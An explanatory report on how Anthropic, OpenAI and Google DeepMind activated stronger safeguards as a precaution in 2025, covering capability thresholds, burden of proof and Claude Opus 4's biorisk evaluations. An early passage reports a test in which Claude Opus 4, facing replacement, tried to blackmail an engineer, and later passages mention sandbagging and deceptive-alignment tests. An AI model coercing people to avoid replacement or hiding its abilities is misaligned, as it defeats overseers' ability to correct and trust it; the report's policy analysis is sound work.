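# Precautionary safeguard activations by frontier AI developers in 2025

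## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

On 22 May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model, under stronger safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had designed these safeguards for models that could help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4's capabilities required the safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model did not need them.

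Two other leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made similar decisions over the next eleven weeks. Each company applied safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and said so openly. Such a decision is a precautionary activation. A reader needs a few terms to understand how a company reaches this decision and to judge whether it decided well.

### The if-then form of a safety policy

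Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety policy that sets out how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence and draws on contributions from more than 100 experts. It is part of a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

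Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These are promises that are mostly not legally binding. Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* points out that a company can change or drop such a policy at will and judges its own compliance. The only outside penalty for a breach is possible damage to the company's reputation.

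Each policy is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer promises to protect it with specific, stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. This version took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

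The other two companies set similar thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The relevant one in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is reached when a model could give significant help to a person or group with few resources, enough to substantially raise their ability to cause a mass casualty event. All three companies are concerned with much the same kind of person, someone who wants to do great harm but lacks the means or the expertise.

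Reaching a capability threshold triggers a safeguard level, a set of protections that a developer applies together. Anthropic calls its numbered levels AI Safety Levels, and it released every model before Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). At that level, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 strengthens both protections and is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It also adds separate programs that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons content in real time.

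A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a safeguard level describes the protections the developer has built around it. A model can therefore run under ASL-3 without having the ability that ASL-3 is meant to contain, and Claude Opus 4 may have been such a model.

### Misuse, misalignment and uplift

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, such as a terrorist using it to plan the production of a pathogen. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, and it can cause harm without a malicious user. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* recounts an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In a scenario where the model faced replacement, it first made reasonable appeals to the people responsible. When those failed, it often tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair.

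Misuse and misalignment call for different safeguards. A filter for weapons questions looks for dangerous requests, but there may be no such request when a model is pursuing its own aims. Anthropic allowed for this in its policy, where one threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For a model at that level, Anthropic promises the ASL-3 security measures and a written case that it has identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has separate levels for misuse and misalignment, with a further group for machine-learning research.

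To assess the risk of misuse, a developer has to ask how much the model adds to what people could do anyway. This is usually called uplift, and it is expressed as the ratio or difference between how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with Claude Opus 4, describes a test in which participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times, or 38 percentage points.

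Any such figure depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. On either baseline, a new model could count as giving dangerous uplift even if a rival's recent model already gave as much.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

A model must fail, or score low on, a rule-out test to be judged below a capability threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it is evidence that the model has reached the threshold. In one group of virology tasks that Anthropic used, a score below 50% counts towards ruling the capability out, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more testing.

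Failing a rule-out test is more informative than passing one, because these tests often cover something a weapon-maker would need but that would not be enough, such as knowledge of laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gives this reason for its multiple-choice questions, which cover information it considers necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. A model that cannot answer them is less likely to be dangerous, but if it can, the developer still knows little about whether it has the other capabilities that severe harm would require.

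Rule-in tests would be more conclusive, but they typically involve trials with human participants, which are much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, and the company deliberately prioritized them for Claude Opus 4. As a result, improving models predictably start to do well on rule-out tests before anyone has obtained a convincing result from a rule-in test. The developer then cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

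Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under ASL-2, having determined that it had not improved enough in the relevant capabilities to need ASL-3. This is the usual outcome, but readers who look only at activations will miss it.

### Crossing, precaution and alert

A confirmed crossing is a developer's finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic would have confirmed a crossing if it had concluded from its trials that Claude Opus 4 could give a person with a science degree significant help towards a weapon. It did not reach that conclusion, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not confirm crossings for the models they released under extra safeguards in the summer of 2025.

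In a precautionary activation, the developer applies the same safeguards without finding that the model has crossed the threshold. The two kinds of activation can look identical from the outside, because the filters and the protections against theft are the same. They differ in what the developer believes about the model, which the public knows only from the developer's own account. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company was not asserting that Claude Opus 4 was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic later attributed the decision to rising evaluation scores, which left it no longer confident that the model could not help people with basic scientific training.

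A precautionary activation does not strictly require a model to be close to a capability threshold, regardless of what Kaplan thought of this particular model. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic allowed for a substantial period in which its models are not demonstrably near a threshold but it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. It would still apply the safeguards during that period. An activation may therefore mean that a model is dangerous, or that it is harmless but the tests are too weak to show it.

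Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which was in force in the summer of 2025, provides for "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. The threshold is a test score set below the Critical Capability Level. A model that scores this high may be close to that level or may have reached it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as did Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that tries several lines of thought at once. Google DeepMind put mitigations in place, tested more often, and reported that Deep Think had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

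Deep Think had enough technical knowledge of certain CBRN scenarios to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The company had not determined whether the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level, and it added safeguards as a precaution pending further study.

Press reports described these events imprecisely. The Decoder reported in *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* that the model had crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas, though it then made clear that this was the early warning threshold. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic had classified Claude Opus 4 as a level three risk, which treats a label for safeguards as a rating of the model. Xataka On presented ASL-3 as a response to the blackmail scenario, an example of misalignment, but Anthropic had activated it as a precaution against misuse involving CBRN weapons.

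Someone who takes the activation of a safeguard as proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold believes more about the model than the developer has established. A developer that expects the public to interpret its precautions this way has another reason to delay them.

### The four cases of 2025

OpenAI activated its safeguards for High capability twice, first with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and three weeks later with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the second activation applies to gpt-5-thinking, the deeper reasoning model within the GPT-5 system. The stated grounds are almost word for word those for ChatGPT agent.

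| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer | Domain | Event | Developer's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | CBRN weapons | Precautionary activation | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Precautionary activation | "do not have definitive evidence" |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind | CBRN | Alert and precautionary activation | "Further study is required" |
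| 7 August | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Precautionary activation | "chosen to take a precautionary approach" |

Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's first ASL-3 release, OpenAI activated its safeguards for High capability for the first time, and a Google DeepMind model was the company's first to set off the alert for chemical and biological risk. Bengio and colleagues draw on the companies' own documents, so their account is good evidence of what the companies decided and the reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence that the companies were right to be unsure.

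All four activations came without confirmation that a model had crossed a capability threshold, which suggests that developers can put safeguards in place before anyone has proved the danger. This matters to policymakers because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. But we can't tell from the lack of confirmation how much evidence the developers already had, and acting on strong but incomplete evidence is less remarkable than acting on very little.

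All four activations concerned misuse rather than misalignment, although Google DeepMind and Anthropic also assessed their models for misalignment. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think against two levels for deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that a model might covertly work against its overseers, and judged that it had reached neither. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment, including a section on blackmail, in the same system card as the ASL-3 decision, but gave only CBRN grounds for activating ASL-3.

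## Writing the rule: what must be shown, and by whom

A developer writes its safety policy before it has the model the policy will cover, so it cannot know how the tests will turn out. It can still decide what happens if the results are unclear, by choosing where to place the burden of proof. An unclear result leaves the existing safeguards in place if the policy requires proof of danger before strengthening them, but brings in stronger ones if the policy requires proof of safety before keeping the existing ones.

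A developer can commit to act when it confirms that a model has crossed a capability threshold, when it cannot rule out a crossing, or when the model reaches an alert threshold set below the capability threshold. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's policy was to act when it could not rule out a crossing, and Google DeepMind's was to act when a model reached an alert threshold. OpenAI's framework came closest to requiring a confirmed crossing, though it allowed the company to act sooner.

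### Anthropic's four-part showing

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a model as ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a listed set of tasks in autonomous operation, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In October 2024 the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that it make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders no longer had a number they could check. Anthropic's reasons were that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

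Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the company first compares a new model with the last one it tested in full. It runs a full assessment if the new model is at least four times ahead in "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can order a full assessment even if neither condition is met.

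In a full assessment, Anthropic has to show that, barring surprising advances, the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold even if a moderately resourced group worked on improving it. The assessment requires threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasts.

A threat model describes who might attack, by which route, where they would get stuck without the AI model, and what harm would follow. Anthropic has to make a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and most serious threats. It must also argue that no untested threat carries substantial risk. Because the company has not examined those threats, this second claim will always rest partly on expert opinion.

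The evaluations must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic has to explain why the model scored as it did and check that a low score reflects the model's ability rather than a badly designed test. If outside organizations have tested the model or a similar one, their findings count too.

Elicitation means getting the best possible performance out of a model, and too little effort can make a capable model look harmless. Anthropic assumes that attackers may bypass the model's refusals or steal its weights, so its researchers test versions without safety training. They also allow for the extra software, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Even with these allowances, the researchers must still fail to get sufficiently useful results.

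Finally, Anthropic informally estimates whether further training and elicitation will raise the scores before the next full assessment. It acknowledges in a footnote that the underlying research questions are still open.

Anthropic can fall short on any of these points, sometimes for reasons that reveal little about the model. An unexplained test result or unfinished elicitation prevents the company from making the showing, just as a high score does. The company also aims to finish testing and decide within about a month, which leaves little time to explain a puzzling result.

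If Anthropic cannot make the required showing, it promises to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It upgrades to the ASL-3 safeguards and assesses the model further to confirm that it does not need ASL-4. The policy's glossary defines ASL-3 as the standard for a model that the company cannot certify as suitable for ASL-2, so the definition depends on what the company can show.

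Footnote 9, which describes possible activations on models not demonstrably close to a threshold, is part of this default. Its wording is a little softer than the main text's, because the company would "choose" to implement the safeguards, whereas in the main text it "will" act as though the model is over the threshold. The main text is the better guide to whether Anthropic was bound to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because it gave the company no way to keep ASL-2 without making the required showing.

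Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Staff compile it in a Capability Report, and the two officers ask for comments from inside and outside the company, though they may collect these after the decision. If they decide to release the model, they share the report and their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy, but neither has to approve the finding.

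### Incomplete evidence at OpenAI

OpenAI has no such default. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders appointed by top management. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

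The framework has no rule for a model that exceeds the indicative score but whose deep dive is inconclusive. It does not require OpenAI to treat such a model as High, and does not mention that option. OpenAI could still do so, because the group reaches its finding by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

Some of OpenAI's provisions lean towards caution. The company treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before it makes a formal finding, although this is a weaker promise than having them in place. The most cautious provision concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. One possible response is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can really do, but OpenAI does not list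 this response for other kinds of doubt about a test.

OpenAI used its discretion when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. It could also have asked for more research, and the framework does not specify whether a release has to wait for the results.

### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

An alert threshold mainly addresses a different uncertainty, about how far models will improve before anyone tests them again. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests with an adequate "safety buffer", so that they gave warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. In the version in force in the summer of 2025, it replaced those intervals with an intention to test regularly. It might test more often, or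 move the alert threshold, if rapid progress made the buffer too small.

A buffer is useful because a developer who acts at the lower score does not have to settle whether the model has reached the higher level. But setting one requires knowing how test scores relate to the dangerous ability and how fast the scores will rise. Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be.

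Google DeepMind also commits to less after an alert than Anthropic does after a failed showing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan, which its internal councils review and approve. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if the model is quite distant from the level, the plan may consist only of further testing, and if the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan may put deployment or development on hold. The 2024 version was firmer on this last point, as the company wrote that it "would" either impose a hold or add protocols such as more precise tests.

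Google DeepMind's rule therefore guarantees a closer assessment and a plan. Whether safeguards follow depends on how close the company judges the model to be to a critical capability level, and the framework sets no default for when the company cannot tell.

### What a low bar costs

Whether a developer should act on a mere possibility depends on what the action costs. As a simple rule, it should act if

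probability of a crossing × share of harm prevented × harm > cost of acting.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing a model that has crossed the threshold, without stronger safeguards, would do 100 units of harm on average. Filters and better security prevent half the harm but have a downside of 1 unit, from blocked legitimate questions and engineers' time. If the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is *p*, they prevent 50*p* units on average, so they are worth having whenever *p* is above 2%. A pause in development prevents all the harm but has a downside of 30 units, so it is better than doing nothing only when *p* is above 30%.

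Even when *p* is 30%, the developer should use the safeguards rather than pause. Compared with the safeguards, a pause prevents 50*p* more units of harm but causes 29 more units of loss, so it is better only when *p* is above 58%.

| Probability of a crossing | Net gain from safeguards | Net gain from a pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −29 | Neither |
| 10% | 4 | −20 | Safeguards |
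| 40% | 19 | 10 | Safeguards |
| 70% | 34 | 40 | Pause |

If a developer requires a confirmed crossing and takes this to mean a probability of 95%, it will go without the safeguards over almost the whole range of probabilities in which they are worth having. At 40%, waiting leads to an average loss of 19 units.

In the example, "ruling out" a crossing means showing that its probability is below 2%. Anthropic says "unlikely" and gives no figure. Many people would call a probability of 10% unlikely, but at 10% the harm the safeguards prevent is five times the burden they impose.

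The bar depends heavily on the inputs. If the safeguards prevented only 5% of the harm, the bar would rise from 2% to 20%. If the harm were 1,000 units, the bar would fall to 0.2%, and a developer could probably never show that a capable model was below it. Anyone who assumes a large enough harm can therefore justify keeping the safeguards on permanently, and a sceptic should ask how much of that harm the safeguards prevent.

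Nobody can yet do this calculation for a real model with much confidence. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe other industries that set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a fixed limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

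Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define how much risk they will accept, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. A developer following this approach would do the arithmetic when drafting its policy, to decide how strong the evidence must be for each kind of safeguard.

### The developer as judge of its own showing

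A burden of proof works in court because someone other than the party decides whether the party has met it. Under all three policies, the developer decides. At Anthropic, the two officers who judge whether the company has met the burden also settle any unintended ambiguity in the policy. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the procedure, but not of whether it reached the right conclusion. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision and can make it without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind relies on its internal councils.

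The developer pays for the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm. In the invented example, a developer that counted only a tenth of the harm would set its bar at 20% instead of 2%. It could do this without lying about the evidence, because phrases such as "compelling case" and "strong evidence" can be interpreted so broadly.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores are based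 on written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Anthropic's default restricts its officers somewhat. To avoid ASL-3, they have to endorse a positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold, and the company promises to publish a summary of that case when it releases the model. If the policy instead required confirmation that the model had crossed the threshold, officers who preferred not to act could avoid ASL-3 by not investigating thoroughly.

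A developer can also change the rule, and all three companies reserve some right to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

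OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind writes more loosely that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. As Stelling and colleagues point out, measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

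Anthropic has since used its power to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and in version 3.0 it turned some unilateral commitments into recommendations for the industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### Ruling out the next level

Once Anthropic treats a model as over one threshold, it must show that the model is below the next. For CBRN weapons, the next threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The company currently takes this to mean that a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could use the model to approximate a world-class state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic must make the same four-part showing for this threshold, so the doubts that led to ASL-3 can arise again.

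Failing the second showing would be far more disruptive. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 in May 2025 because it had prepared the safeguards. For ASL-4, it had written only that it expected to require that standard and would add details later. A model that failed the second showing would therefore not have met the policy's conditions for deployment, an outcome closer to the pause in the example than to the filters. OpenAI's framework is more explicit. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

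In the example, a 2% chance of a crossing justified the low-burden safeguards but fell far short of justifying the pause. The harm at the next level would probably be greater, which is a reason for a lower bar there too. Even so, a developer can most easily follow the rule-out default when the safeguards are ready and impose little burden, and it has the strongest motive to judge the evidence generously when it would otherwise have to hold the model back.

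Anthropic had promised in 2023 to prepare for this situation by defining ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", and specifically by defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models. The company would then always have guardrails for its next model without having to define every level at the outset.

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company may have abandoned this promise. He argued that it was treating the model as ASL-3 while its policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

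An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed how the levels work. After publication, the company added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally promised detailed "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds, and that the policy did not contain the evaluations.

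The policy documents support parts of both accounts. Version 2.2 contains the higher CBRN threshold, but Anthropic had withdrawn the promise about evaluations on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. Anthropic explains in the change log that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal in that log, but Lovely found that the main version history on the company's website did not flag it.

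Anthropic therefore broke no rule in force in May 2025, but it had dropped a promise shortly before the promise would have applied. The spokesperson disputed that the company can update its policy at any time, saying that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure determines who can drop a promise, but it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping this one.

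A reader who commented on Lovely's article asked whether the old promise had come due, since Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The 2023 text can be read either way. One passage sets the deadline at the point when the company "reaches" ASL-3, which could mean a confirmed crossing. Another sets it at the point when a model triggers the ASL-3 evaluations, which can happen without a confirmed crossing. A developer can avoid this argument by stating in its policy that a precautionary activation creates all the same duties as a confirmed crossing.

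## Testing whether a capability can be ruled out: Claude Opus 4

After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to revise them.

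Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already been difficult to assess. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the first results were complicated enough to need several rounds of argument between the Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests, and the Alignment Stress Testing team, which criticizes its conclusions. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 but wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3. In May, as Anthropic was finishing the new safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to be "proactively prepared".

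This order of events affects how to read the test results. Anthropic writes that it concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both of its new models and ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4. It does not list ruling out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. A company that has already committed to the safeguards has little reason to spend weeks proving them unnecessary, so Anthropic's failure to rule out the capability may partly reflect limited effort. On the other hand, its testers were under less pressure to interpret a worrying score generously. Under the policy's default, a failure to rule out the capability would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

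### What Anthropic tested

The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological ones, which it considers potentially the most harmful. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks and gives the company only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic also withholds some of its biological scores and thresholds because it considers them too sensitive.

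The company tested several snapshots (versions saved during training) of each model, including some "helpful-only" versions with no safety training. Different snapshots did best in different areas, and the internal report to the decision-makers used the highest score from any of them. The system card mostly gives the released model's scores, so the decision-makers may have seen somewhat higher numbers than the public did.

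### The uplift trial

The uplift trial addressed the question behind the threshold more directly than the other tests. Each group had 8 to 10 people and up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

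Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. When it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic explained that it had set these thresholds by considering a real-world trial, in which people would also need materials, practical skills and persistence. To be conservative, it used similar thresholds for a written exercise.

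The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports ratios to the control score of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical failures.

The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out ASL-3. The margin was small. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the group with Opus 4 had averaged 70%, seven points more than it did, or if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a control group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

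Changing the grading can also change the uplift ratio. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The thresholds stayed at 2.8 and 5.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out another problem with the upper line. It was set at five times the control group's score of 25%, which is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and no model could have reached the line. In that case the trial could fail to rule out the capability, but its ratio could never confirm that a model had crossed the line.

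Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative upper threshold but did not define the term. Ho and Berg guess that it means the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, and Opus 4 scored 0.60. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also treated an average score of 80% with the model's help as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities, which is a threshold a group could reach. Anthropic does not list this threshold for Opus 4, and the group using that model would have fallen 17 points short of it.

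### How uncertain the ratio is

Anthropic does not define the ± in its account of the trial, and the uncertainty of the ratio depends heavily on what it means. Suppose first that it is a standard deviation, which describes how widely individual participants' scores varied, and that each group had nine people. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The standard error of each average, which measures how far it might be off by chance, is 13 / √9 ≈ 4.3 points.
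- As a share of the averages, this is 0.173 for the control group (4.3 / 25) and 0.069 for the Opus 4 group (4.3 / 63).
- The relative standard error of the ratio is about √(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186.
- The rounded averages give a ratio of 63 / 25 = 2.52, so the 95% interval is about 2.52 ± 1.96 × 0.186 × 2.52, or 1.6 to 3.4.

The ± could instead be a 95% margin of error on each average, or the standard error itself. The same method gives these intervals:

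| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.6 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Standard error | below 1 to 5.3 | below 1 to 3.6 |

If the ± is a standard error, the interval for Opus 4 runs from no help to above the upper threshold, so the trial result is consistent with either an acceptable model or a dangerous one.

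Anthropic probably did not mean the ± figures as standard errors. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25%, most of the control group would have had to score close to zero and a few close to 100%, which is hard to believe when everyone made critical failures. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported 50% ± 21% for one group. If 21 points were the standard error for nine people, the standard deviation would be 63 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

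The other two readings are harder to choose between. A standard deviation is natural to report for a small group, but Anthropic treats a ± as a margin of error elsewhere in the same system card. Under either reading, the interval for Opus 4 contains 2.8 and stops well short of 5, while the interval for Sonnet 4 lies entirely below 2.8.

If the reported margins are standard deviations and we ignore all other evidence, the chance that Opus 4's true ratio was above 2.8 is a little more than one in four. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a pass, as a company that compared only the averages with the threshold would have done.

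Anthropic could have made the same argument about Claude Sonnet 3.7. With nine people per group, the interval for one of that model's trials would have run from about 1.3 to 2.85, just above the acceptable limit of 2.8. But the chance of a true ratio above that limit would have been only about 3%, so the two models differ only in degree on this test.

These intervals account only for chance differences between small groups, and a method designed for small samples would widen them somewhat. They do not account for possible flaws in the rubric, or for the possibility that paid participants behave differently from someone who really wants a weapon. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimate.

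### Virology, knowledge and expert judgement

The other tests did not settle the matter, because their results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
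| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Near human level |
| SecureBio design test | One of ten cases completed in full | None | None |
| Expert red-teaming | None; written judgement | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

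Opus 4's results on the long-form virology tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, alarmed Anthropic most. The company developed the tasks with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on the first task and between the rule-out and rule-in lines on the second.

The 83% is the highest score in five tries ("max of 5"), and the 72% is a "pass@5" rate, where a task counts as a success if any of five tries works. Using the best attempt is sensible in a rule-out test because an attacker can try repeatedly. A high best-of-five score is less convincing as evidence that a model has reached a threshold, because the attacker also has to recognize which attempt is right.

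Anthropic makes this point about a different test. On a question set called creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its best answers from 30 attempts scored 81%. The company considers the average more realistic because an attacker could not check which answers were correct. If the same is true of the virology tasks, the 83% overstates how useful the model would be to a novice.

The knowledge questions gave the opposite result. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. Anthropic's threshold was expert performance or better on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33.

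Opus 4's low score is poor evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability if the test cannot distinguish it from models that other testers found clearly weaker. Sonnet 4 also scored 17, and Anthropic lists two earlier models at 18, although it originally reported 17 for one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because people do the grading.

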